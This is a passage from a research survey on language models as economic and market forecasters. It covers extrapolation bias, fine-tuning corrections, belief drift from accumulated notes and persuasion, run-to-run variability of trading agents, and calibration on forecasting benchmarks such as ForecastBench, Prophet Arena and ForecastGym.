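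Anesti and colleagues then asked later OpenAI models about current inflation without giving them any price news. The average answer was about 3 percentage points higher for each year later a model was released, even among models with the same official training cut-off. The researchers suspect that training on user feedback had leaked information about the surge into the models. Upgrading an agent's model could therefore change the agent's starting estimate of inflation without the operator noticing.

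*Bridging Expectation Signals* (Wang and Liu, 2026) studies how much weight a language model gives to news compared with its earlier belief. It starts from the Kalman filter, a standard rule for combining an old estimate with noisy new data. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the new figure, and further when that figure is more reliable. The new estimate is a weighted average of the two, so the weights sum to one. Wang and Liu's "behavioural" version lets the weights sum to any number and lets two pieces of news weaken or strengthen each other.

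In 720 trials, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played either a household forecasting its income or a chief executive forecasting profits. Each started from an expected growth rate of 3% and received two pieces of news, one about its own income or firm and one about national output, each of +5% or −5%. All three models gave more weight to the personal news than to the national news. As a household, GPT-4o gave them weights of 0.65 and 0.54, so the weights on the news alone sum to more than one. Its household forecast rose by 4 points after two pieces of good news but fell by 8 after two pieces of bad news.

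A weighted average of 3%, 5% and 5% cannot exceed 5%, but when answering as households, GPT-4o averaged 7.0% and Gemini 9.3%. That looks like a strong overreaction, though the wording may partly explain it. Answering as a chief executive, DeepSeek-V3 gave exactly 8% in all 30 trials with two pieces of good news, which is reasonable if the 5% comes on top of the earlier 3%. The experiment also can't measure the weight on the earlier belief, which Wang and Liu put at 0.48 for GPT-4o's households, because that belief was 3% in every trial. A model that used it would look the same as one that was simply optimistic.

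### What extrapolation does at a regime shift

Gao and colleagues' estimates imply that such a forecaster would be most optimistic just before a long rise reverses and most pessimistic just before a long fall does. The weights that Qwen gave to the past 12 months of returns sum to about 0.77, assuming that the four monthly weights the paper doesn't list are similar to those of neighbouring months. Suppose a share gains 2% a month for a year and then starts losing 2% a month. At the peak, past returns add about 1.5 percentage points to the next month's forecast. One month of losses reduces that contribution to roughly zero, a second reduces it to −0.5 points, and a full year of losses reduces it to −1.5.

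An agent that sized its positions in proportion to these forecasts would hold the most shares at the peak, and in that sense would be overconfident late in a trend. This conclusion is based only on the size of the forecasts, because none of these studies tested whether a model's stated confidence also rises as a trend continues.

The delay in this example is short because the latest month gets half the total weight. The model forecasts as if it had a very short data window, so a single meaningless 10% fall would lower its next forecast by 3.9 points. Since monthly returns are mostly noise, reacting to false turns is probably a bigger problem for such an agent than reacting late to real ones.

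Delay is a bigger problem at long horizons, as in the inflation experiment. It also depends on how an event unfolds. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (2026) presents a theory of human expectations in which people who extrapolate overreact immediately to a shock whose effect peaks at once, but only later to one whose effect builds gradually.

None of these financial experiments inserts a known shift into a series and follows the forecasts through it. The closest test comes from outside finance. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, 1,000 random numbers with an average of 300 and then more with an average of 700. They measured the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible next number rather than asking it for a forecast. The average of its predictions moved quickly to 700, whereas averaging all the data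 would still have given a forecast of 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The spread of its predictions widened after the switch, which is a sensible response to a surprise, and took about 300 tokens (the numbers and commas that the model reads) to return to normal. When the average switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster at later switches.

But this shift was very easy to detect. The average moved by four standard deviations, so each number provided 8 nats of evidence. A doubling of volatility provides about a tenth as much per day, and a fall of 22 percentage points in a share's annual return provides only about 0.004 nats per day. The result shows that a language model can abandon an old pattern quickly, but a market shift would rarely be so obvious.

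Language models can also help date past shifts. In *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 23 shifts in the Treasury market, and about 20 of them matched the study's list of 26. A language model combined with a standard statistical test recovered all 26. However, a model's training data may include accounts of past shifts, and recognising shifts in hindsight is easier than forecasting them.

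Language models also have difficulty forecasting the timing of change outside finance. In *RAP* (2026), agents repeatedly forecast which research topics would attract attention. They changed their answers from date to date, but not at the right times. For nearly every model and task, the researchers could improve accuracy by reassigning the probabilities among the dates.

### Can training remove the bias?

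Chen and colleagues argued that extrapolation would be hard to remove because it is embedded in the text models learn from. GPT-4 could define extrapolation bias when asked, but telling it to act as a sophisticated hedge fund investor barely changed its forecasts.

Other attempts to fix the problem with instructions have had limited success. When Gao and colleagues told Qwen to be a sophisticated rational investor, the weight it put on last month's return rose from 0.394 to 0.430. Explaining extrapolation bias and telling the model to avoid it lowered the weight to 0.234. In Bini and colleagues' tests, asking models to be rational worked slightly better, raising the share of rational answers to questions about beliefs by 3.3 percentage points. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models still departed from Bayes' rule when told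 to follow it.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples, worked much better. Gao and colleagues left Qwen's original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, at a cost of a few hundred dollars. For the AR(1) task, they used about 30,000 examples with the best forecast as the correct answer. On new series, the coefficients that had indicated overreaction shrank to between −0.073 and −0.003, none of them statistically distinguishable from zero. The spread of the one-period forecasts, measured by their standard deviation, also came close to the ideal, which follows from the formula for the process:

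| Persistence | Best forecasts | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

For stocks, the model was trained on actual returns from 2001 to 2011, with 2012 to 2015 used to decide when to stop training, and tested on 2016 to 2024. The weight on last month's return fell from 0.394 to −0.120. The forecasts went from pointing in the wrong direction on average to pointing in the right one, though the new forecasts explained only about 0.1% of the variation in returns. The correction therefore holds outside the training data, and the bias is not a fixed property of language models.

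But the fine-tuned model made new errors. Its return forecasts averaged 2.9% a month, or about 41% a year, while actual returns averaged 1.1% a month. The original model's average forecast had been right. In the AR(1) task, the fine-tuned model's two-period forecasts averaged about 6 for low-persistence series whose true average was zero. Wang and Liu got a similar result when they fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model to follow a Kalman filter. In the household role, the model learned the weights on the news almost exactly, but its answers were 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points too high in all four scenarios. Fine-tuning seems to correct how forecasts respond to news more reliably than it corrects their average level.

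It is also unclear whether the correction would hold after a regime shift. The fine-tuned model learned that returns tend to reverse, and it predicted a reversal about two and a half times as strong as the one in the test years. In a period when returns tended to continue, it would be wrong in the opposite direction. The test years included the 2020 crash and the 2022 inflation, but Gao and colleagues report only the average over the whole period.

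### How far the results carry over to trading agents

The results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. A one-paragraph warning reduced the weight Qwen gave to the latest return by about 40%, and GPT-4o extrapolated less from price charts than from numbers. Developers write different prompts for their agents, often thousands of words long, so coefficients from these experiments are a poor guide to any particular agent's behavior.

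The models are also mostly from 2023 and 2024, and far more capable ones have replaced them. In Bini and colleagues' tests, newer and larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs, so current models may extrapolate less over short horizons. These experiments also mostly measure a model's unaided guess, but many agents can write and run code, and a model that fits a regression before answering might avoid the bias altogether.

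The artificial series are much more predictable than markets. At a persistence of 0.4, the previous value explains 16% of the variation in the next one. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) uses more realistic simulated returns, in which the best predictor explains at most 1% of the variation.

The models had no money at stake and usually did not have to trade on their forecasts. Bini and colleagues did ask models how much of an imaginary 1,000 units they would invest after seeing a stock's price chart. The larger models had made better one-period forecasts than the smaller ones, but they were also more influenced by the visually prominent parts of the chart, which also influence people.

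## Experiments on how an agent's beliefs change over time

The experiments so far put each question to a model with little else in its prompt. When an agent trades for months, its prompt also contains a growing record of news, trades and its own notes, any of which can change its forecast. Researchers test for this by asking a model for a belief, letting it read or converse, and then asking again. The most direct tests cover moral and political questions. Studies of market agents are less direct, but they measure how much an agent's answers vary when nothing has changed, which researchers need to know before they can identify drift.

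### Persuasion, reading and research

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested six models in this way. Before and after each activity, they asked each model to choose between a statement and its opposite. They also gave it a task to complete with made-up software tools, and its choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply approval of veganism.

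In the debates, two models argued opposite sides of a question. In the persuasion tests, one model spent ten rounds trying to change the other's mind using a set method, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In the other tests, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or researched the same kind of material on the web and wrote a report. The table shows the range across four models in the first two rows and six in the others.

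| Activity | Topics | Stated answers changed | Tool choices changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Safety, morality | 24–55% | 18–41% |
| Persuasion with facts | Safety, morality | 24–73% | 19–43% |
| Reading | Politics | 7–27% | 9–26% |
| Web research | Politics | 2–11% | 8–25% |

GPT-5 changed 72.7% of its answers when another model presented facts, but only 13.5% after reading and 1.7% after research. The gap may be due as much to the questions as to the activity. The first test used safety questions that one model had answered and another had refused, while the reading tests used survey questions on issues such as gun control.

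After web research, five of the six models changed their tool choices more often than they changed their stated answers. Grok 4 changed 24.7% of its tool choices and 10.8% of its answers. A trading agent might likewise repeat last month's forecast but trade differently, so a tester needs to record both forecasts and trades.

Many of the changes were probably due to chance. After reading, Claude 4 Sonnet changed 18.4% of its answers, but the net movement towards the politics of the text was only 4.5 percentage points, which means about 11% of answers moved towards the text and 7% moved away. A model that is close to undecided may change its answer simply because someone asks again.

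It is also unclear what in a text changes a model's answers. Geng and colleagues blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question in a selection of conservative texts. Grok 4 still changed 90% of its answers, the same as with the full texts, which fits the researchers' view that overall framing matters more than particular facts. DeepSeek-V3.1's share fell from 16.7% to 6.7%, which fits that view less well. If framing matters most, a month of optimistic market commentary could raise an agent's forecast for a company even if it contained no news about the company.

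### How much answers vary when nothing has changed

Language models give fairly stable advice on long-term investing. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), models recommended how much of a household's portfolio to hold in stocks. When a model received the same prompt twice, its recommended share differed by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the household's answer to a question about risk moved the share by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average, so the recommendations changed mostly in response to the information in the prompt.

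Individual trades vary much more. Barton and colleagues replayed saved market situations three times each and did not let the agents stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of situations, and two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. Some of this variation is harmless, because the agents were following loosely worded strategies that several trades could satisfy.

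*AlphaForgeBench* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2026) found that models choosing whether to buy, hold or sell made different sequences of trades when given identical data, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely next word. The models also tended to sell an asset and immediately buy it back, and specifying a minimum holding period in the prompt did not fully stop this. Zhang, You and colleagues argue that the model judges each situation afresh, so a tiny change in the data can change its action.

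An agent's trades can change much more than the forecasts behind them. If an agent expects a share to rise 0.05% one day and fall 0.05% the next, it might buy and then sell, though its belief has hardly changed. The instability largely disappeared when the models wrote their strategy once as code and ordinary software ran it. With this setup, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 changed the average Sharpe ratio by less than 0.01.

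These differences add up over a long test. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, had six models trade through past markets for most of a year at a time. Returns from two runs of the same model with different random seeds differed by 5.2 percentage points on average. The seed also determined the aliases that hid company names in some runs, but the aliases were not the main cause, because reruns with the same seed differed by 5.4 points, though some of those reruns followed small changes to the code. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Anyone who compared one run with notes and one without could easily mistake a random five-point gap for the effect of the notes.

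The spread is sometimes narrower. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), the returns of two simple agents had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points across three repeats, in three test periods in 2025.

Much of the variation between responses to the same prompt seems to arise when the model writes its answer in words. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a model wrote advice in words and then translated it into numbers. Repeating only the translation changed the numbers somewhat, but most of the variation came from writing new advice from the same prompt. If an agent keeps notes, its later sessions will read whichever version the model happened to write.

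Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, measured how often models repeat the same wording. They ran five models 16 times in each condition on office tasks such as answering questions about banks' annual reports. On those questions at zero temperature, two small models gave identical text every time, Llama 3.3 70B did so in 75% of runs, and GPT-OSS-120B in 12.5%. One known cause of this variation is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly alters the arithmetic.

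Khatchadourian and Franco conclude that small models are the safer choice for regulated work, but they tested only five models, which is too few to separate the effect of size from other differences. Their measure also counts two answers as different even when they give the same figure in different words. Their comparison of providers is weaker still, because they ran Qwen on a local machine and Granite in the cloud. The comparison shows that both setups can be consistent, but not that one model would behave the same in both.

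Model updates can also change an agent's beliefs. In the inflation experiments by Anesti and colleagues, later OpenAI models gave higher estimates without any new information in the prompt. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) collected monthly picks of Spanish shares from several chatbots, whose underlying models changed during the study. One provider, Perplexity, may route each question to a different model and does not disclose which one answered.

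### Telling justified revision from drift

A change in belief that is too large to be chance may still be a sensible response to news. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to separate justified changes from unjustified ones by controlling when evidence arrives. Their benchmark contains 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products, each with 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions, a simulated user receives new evidence. In others, the user receives none, but the model has an opportunity to nudge the user towards a different view.

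After each session, the model estimates the user's position on several scales from −1 to 1. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the share of evidence sessions in which this estimate moves by more than 0.15, minus the same share for no-evidence sessions. A model that revised its estimate by that much in 80% of evidence sessions and 30% of no-evidence sessions would score +0.50. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the small Llama-3 8B +0.19.

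The index measures only how often the estimate moves, not whether it moves in the right direction or by the right amount. The benchmark's separate drift score has a more serious problem, because a model gets a perfect score whatever it does if the user's view did not change. The published formula compares the direction of the model's update with the direction in which the user's view changed, and this comparison comes out as zero when there was no change.

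Also, the beliefs in this test are the user's, so even a perfect score would not show that a model's own views were stable. But the same design would work for an agent's market forecasts. A tester could record how often the agent revises a forecast in weeks with and without relevant news.

A made-up example shows what such a test should catch. Suppose an agent forecasts a 60% chance that a chip maker will beat the market this quarter. The company then reports strong earnings, which are twice as likely if the agent is right as if it is wrong. Bayes' rule raises the forecast to 75%, and the agent writes in its notes that demand is strong and the thesis is confirmed. No news arrives in the next two weeks, but each week the agent rereads its notes and counts the earnings again as new evidence. In the fourth week a large customer cuts its orders, which is three times as likely if the thesis is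 wrong as if it is right.

| Week | Event | Forecast the evidence supports | Agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong earnings | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | No news, rereads notes | 75% | 86% |
| 3 | No news, rereads notes | 75% | 92% |
| 4 | Customer cuts orders | 50% | 80% |

The agent responds to the bad news exactly as strongly as it should, so a tester who checked only that response would miss the drift, which happened in the two quiet weeks. At even odds, the Kelly rule would have the agent stake 60% of its account in week 4, when the evidence no longer supports any bet. Rerunning week 4 with the original news reports instead of the notes would reveal the problem, because a forecaster that counted each report once would forecast 50%.

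Real agents may double-count less than this, or not at all. Good notes could even reduce errors by preserving evidence that has dropped out of the agent's prompt.

### Switching between trading styles

An agent can also keep a trading style for too long. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents*, simulated trading in five S&P 500 stocks during 2024 with 32 agents. Each agent used either a technical style, based on prices and trading volumes, or a fundamental style, based on company accounts. Every ten trading days, it saw its own profit, the average profit of agents using the other style and the number of agents using each, then decided whether to switch. The simulator also tracked what each agent would have earned with the other style.

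The prompts gave half of the agents a particular concern about falling behind in wealth. If that concern made them follow past performance, they should have switched styles after the other style had done much better. With GPT-4o-mini, the other style's lead before a switch was larger for the agent with this trait than for the agent without it in 68% of pairs (p = 0.04). With the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models, the figure was between 51% and 59%, too close to 50% to rule out chance. The GPT-4o-mini result could also be due to chance, since the researchers ran 16 such tests (four traits on four models) and about one in 20 would reach p < 0.05 by chance.

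Prompting agents to be averse to losses had a clearer effect. With all four models, these agents were more likely to keep their style after their results worsened. When Li, Wan and colleagues removed the traits and grouped the agents at random, the differences disappeared. So the wording of the prompt influenced style switching more reliably than the agents' results did.

Ten days of results may be too few for an agent to act on, however. By the earlier calculation, even when a good strategy loses its edge completely, the loss typically takes years to show in its returns, so an agent that switched after every bad two weeks would mostly be reacting to noise. It would still earn credit under the researchers' score for switching to whichever style had just done better. A fairer test would make one style clearly worse for a long time and measure how soon the agents abandoned it. The four models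 tested are also fairly old.

### Changes in an agent's writing before drawdowns

If an agent's reasoning deteriorates before it loses money, the decline might be visible in its writing. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) looked for such signs in eight records, each a year long, of language models making weekly decisions about the S&P 500, Bitcoin and Ether. Each week's text included the agent's reasons, notes on risk and target weights. Xue converted the texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Xue then compared normal weeks with "pre-failure" weeks, defined as the four weeks before each of 80 low points in the accounts.

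The texts became more alike before the low points. Xue measured this with effective rank, roughly the number of independent ways in which a group of texts differ. With one kind of embedding, effective rank was lower than normal before 97.5% of the low points, by 8.7 on average. With another, it was lower before 85% of them, by 4.9 on average. In one record it fell from 27.7 to 20.6. The agents' vocabulary stayed about as varied as before, so they were not just repeating a few words. Around the largest drawdowns in four records, a simple classifier based on the plans separated pre-failure weeks from normal ones with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 91%, where guessing would give 50%.

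These results do not show that the signal could have warned of a low point in advance. Researchers can identify the lowest point only after the account has recovered, and the account is usually already falling in the weeks before it, so the agents may have been writing about losses that had begun. To test whether the signal gives a warning, a researcher would have to calculate it each week from past data alone, set an alarm threshold beforehand and count the false alarms. Xue does not claim to have shown that the signal can predict failures in live use.

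The sample is also less informative than it looks. The 52-week record has ten low points, and the four-week periods before them would cover 40 weeks if none overlapped, so either few weeks are normal or many are counted more than once. With a more modern embedding, the reported fall in effective rank was as large as 280. That figure cannot be an effective rank in the usual sense, because 52 texts can differ in at most 52 independent ways.

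The signal was much weaker when agents gave only target weights and no reasons. The weights narrowed before low points for GPT-5.5 and slightly for Claude Opus 4.7, but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Xue also examined internal states, but those of a small Qwen model that read the decisions afterwards. Barton and colleagues made the same substitution. The commercial models that made the decisions do not expose their internal states, so what happens inside them before a loss remains unknown.

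### What a test of market beliefs would need

On moral and political questions, there is direct evidence that reading and conversation can change a model's answers and its choice of tools, at least immediately afterwards. Geng and colleagues did not measure how long the changes last. For markets, the closest equivalent is another of Xue's experiments, in which agents received false reports that they had repeatedly broken risk limits. Late in the test, Gemini planned to invest 51% of its account, compared with 64% when the reports were true, and Claude planned to invest 89% instead of 99%. GPT-5.5 planned 90% instead of 94%, but it also planned 90% in another run with true reports, so the difference may be due to chance.

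That experiment shows that misleading text can change an agent's target positions. But the agents had some reason to believe the reports, and they were not asked to forecast the market. The experiment therefore does not show whether an agent's own notes gradually make it too bullish or too bearish.

A tester could answer this by running copies of the same agent side by side for months. One group would keep its notes, a second would have its notes erased each day, and a third would read neutral text of the same length, to check whether prompt length alone has an effect. All the copies would receive the same news and prices. Before placing any trade, each copy would state the probability that a given share will beat the market over the next month, and the tester would record both the forecast and the trade.

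Each group would need many copies because results vary between runs. If returns follow a bell curve, Wang's average gap of 5.2 percentage points implies a standard deviation of about 4.6. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect of the notes on returns, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need more than 80 copies with notes and as many without. Forecasts would probably need fewer, because they aren't affected by luck in which trades make money.

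The tester would also have to keep the model fixed. The safest choice is an open-weight model on the tester's own machines, since a provider can change a hosted model during the experiment. With a dated log of news, the tester could see which revisions had a cause, although price moves are also evidence and can happen in weeks with little news. At the end, the tester could erase the agent's notes and ask again to see whether it returns to its original view.

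A test of a few months may not include a regime shift, when stale notes would do the most damage. The tester could run the same groups in an artificial market with a shift at a known date and compare how long agents with and without notes take to change their forecasts.

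## Forecasting tests on events that have not yet happened

Questions about the future are the cleanest test of calibration because no training text can contain the outcome. Researchers record a model's probability while a question is open, then compare it with the outcome. Many of the questions come from prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. The price roughly shows how likely traders think the event is.

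Waiting for events to happen is slow, so some researchers use past questions and try to keep the answers from the model. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models without web search on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions. They assumed that the half resolved after late June 2025 were too recent for the models to have memorised. But according to the dates they list, the training data for three of the four Claude models extended past that point, in one case to January 2026.

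Models that can search are harder to test on past events because the search results can reveal the outcome. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) saved search results while questions were open, then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with the search services' date filters on, the new results practically revealed the outcome for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the service.

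### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Researchers average these scores over all the questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

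Suppose an agent forecasts whether a share will rise on each of ten days:

| Forecast chance of a rise | Days | Days the share rose | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

Its Brier score is 0.22. A formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the frequencies. The gap is 0.2 on half the days and zero on the others, so the error is half of 0.2², or 0.02. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate days with different chances of a rise. The share rose on 40% of all days, and each group's frequency is 20 percentage points away from that, so resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. Uncertainty depends only on the events and equals 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. The total is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22.

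A forecaster who said 40% every day would have no calibration error but also no resolution, and would get a Brier score of 0.24. The overconfident agent gets a better score, even though its 80% forecasts would lead it to bet too much. Some studies therefore also report the expected calibration error, the average absolute gap between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, which is 10 percentage points for this agent.

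### Comparisons with experts and market prices

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in October 2025 the best model trailed superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had probably closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

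The human forecasts date from 2024, however, and current models answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for the difference statistically. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself lists the same weakness.

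Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots both answered 99 questions. The score for each question is 100 times the logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the professionals' probability. The bots averaged −1.25, compared with −20 a year earlier, when they typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 in the summer round. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

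Market prices are harder to beat. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and the forecasters receive the current price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by August 2026, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had done worse than that price. None, including the superforecasters' median forecast, had beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons.

Prophet Arena, another live test, reports calibration as well as accuracy. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, gave 23 models the same news and market prices for 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025. These are some of the results:

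| Forecaster | Brier score | Expected calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 4.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 6.0 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 6.9 |

GPT-5's lead over the market is within the margin of error, and the models could see the market's prices. Tao and colleagues hid the prices from the models in ForecastGym, which opened 150 questions in September 2026 and has scored 144 of them. Four models had Brier scores between 0.217 and 0.244 on their last forecasts, worse than the market's 0.176. GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released after the questions had resolved, scored 0.208.

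The average of the four models' forecasts was as well calibrated as the market but had only about half its resolution. The lower resolution seems to be due mainly to missing information. For one album, the searches found first-week sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market put a 99% chance on more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The models read only saved search results, so a more elaborate agent might have found better evidence.

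The average also did not show that one model, Claude Sonnet 5, was poorly calibrated. Events to which it gave about a 5% chance happened 38% of the time.

### Economic and financial questions

Financial questions make up a small part of most of these tests. Sports account for 76% of the events in Prophet Arena, for example. In ForecastGym, the models came within 0.004 of the market's Brier score on standard sports bets, and almost all of their shortfall against the market came from questions about culture and subjects such as economics, business and politics. A good overall score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model forecasts inflation or share prices.

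AI systems do best on ForecastBench's "dataset" questions, which software generates from sources such as American economic statistics and Yahoo! Finance. In July 2026, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on an early leaderboard for these questions. But the questions also cover armed conflicts and Wikipedia pages, so the ranking does not measure financial forecasting alone.

Li, Li and Cong split their results by subject. On 178 cryptocurrency questions from the later period, the four Claude models scored between 0.164 and 0.176, better than their overall scores of 0.183 to 0.192. These questions may just have been easier, for instance if many were about unlikely prices. The 14 finance questions were too few to rank the models. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.101 on them and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 0.218. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), which had models trade on Kalshi, the share of financial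 bets that won ranged from 0% to 55% across models.

One ForecastGym question shows how an agent's notes can affect an economic forecast. Before the Norwegian central bank's interest-rate decision in September, all four models stressed softer inflation in their notes. The probability they gave a rate rise drifted down while the market's went up, and the bank then raised rates. The models also read new search results every two days, so the notes may not have been the only cause.

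Across all questions, notes helped slightly on balance. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had its notes and previous forecast, its Brier score, averaged over each question's lifetime, was 0.228, compared with 0.237 when it had neither (lower is better). Its forecast also changed less from one reading to the next, by an average of 4.5 percentage points rather than 8.4.

Traders also need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a market crash if inflation passes 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A model's good record on unconditional questions may therefore not carry over to questions about what would follow a regime shift.

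### Obtaining and correcting a confidence figure

These tests mostly ask the model to state a probability. This works with any model, including those that hide their internal calculations.

A second method calculates the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to its next token, the unit of text it writes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads these probabilities when the model has written "0." and is about to write the next digit of its confidence. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 7 counts as 0.75. If the model gives a 60% chance to the digit 7 and 40% to the digit 5, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.55, or 67%. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities.

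The third method is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much its answers agree. Agreement can be misleading for forecasts, because a model that assigns a 55% chance to a share rising may answer "rise" 20 times out of 20, which would look like certainty. Averaging the stated probabilities avoids this problem. Metaculus's own bots combine five forecasts for each question.

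It is unclear which method gives the best calibration for financial forecasts. Yang and colleagues found that calibration in Prophet Arena stayed stable when they changed the prompt or the method of estimating probabilities. But in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), prompting for forecasts in narrative form led two Claude models to assign a 50% probability to events that happened 80% of the time.

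An operator can also correct the probabilities afterwards. Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a number the operator estimates from past forecasts. If that number is 2, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 67% (odds of 2 to 1). Platt scaling also lets the operator shift all the forecasts up or down. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), a study of confidence that models express in words, Platt scaling worked better than temperature scaling and two other standard methods.

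Such corrections keep forecasts in the same order, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) notes for its fitted Platt scaling. They can fix poor calibration but not a model's difficulty in telling likely events from unlikely ones, which was the main weakness in ForecastGym.

A correction derived from other data can make forecasts less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed formula designed for models that stay too close to 50%, which turns a forecast of 70% into 81%. The formula worsened the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.154. Makers of Metaculus bots disagree about whether to adjust forecasts this way.

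Training a model to give better-calibrated confidence has a similar limit. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors* reports that fine-tuning reduced the expected calibration error of the agreement method from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on questions like those in the training data. On different kinds of questions, the error fell from 30.5 to 18.2 points, still slightly above the error on familiar questions before fine-tuning. The questions had known answers, and some were mathematics problems, but a forecaster would also face unfamiliar cases in a regime shift.

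### Calibration in turbulent markets

An average can hide a regime shift even if errors in calm and turbulent markets do not cancel out, as long as most forecasts come from calm periods. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 forecasts, all of 70%:

| Period | Forecasts | Came true | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 900 | 630 | 70% |
| Turbulent | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Both | 1,000 | 675 | 67.5% |

The overall gap is 2.5 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated agent would show a gap at least that large by chance about one time in 12, so a tester would probably not worry. In the turbulent period the gap is 25 points, and the calibration error in Murphy's formula is 100 times the overall figure. An agent following the Kelly rule at even odds would stake 40% of its account on each of the 100 forecasts in that period, when the right stake is zero.

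Recalibrating on all 1,000 forecasts would barely help, because it would lower the agent's 70% forecasts to 67.5% in both periods. The operator would need a separate correction for turbulent markets, estimated from far fewer forecasts, many of them about the same few events.

ForecastBench, Prophet Arena, ForecastGym and the Metaculus tournaments split their main results by subject, question type or time left before the event, but not by market turbulence. ForecastGym's first batch also covers only two weeks, which is too short to compare regimes.

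Two studies examine how errors in volatility forecasts vary with market conditions. *Latent-Regime Bias Auditing for Volatility Forecasting* (2026) sorts trading days into regimes using measures such as volatility, trading volume and drawdown, then checks whether each forecaster's predictions are too high or too low within each regime. *Regime-aware financial volatility forecasting via in-context learning* (2026) found that language models' volatility forecasts were reasonable in calm periods but much worse in turbulent ones. Both studies measure errors in a forecast number, so they don't show whether events that a model gives a 70% chance still happen about 70% of the time in a crisis.

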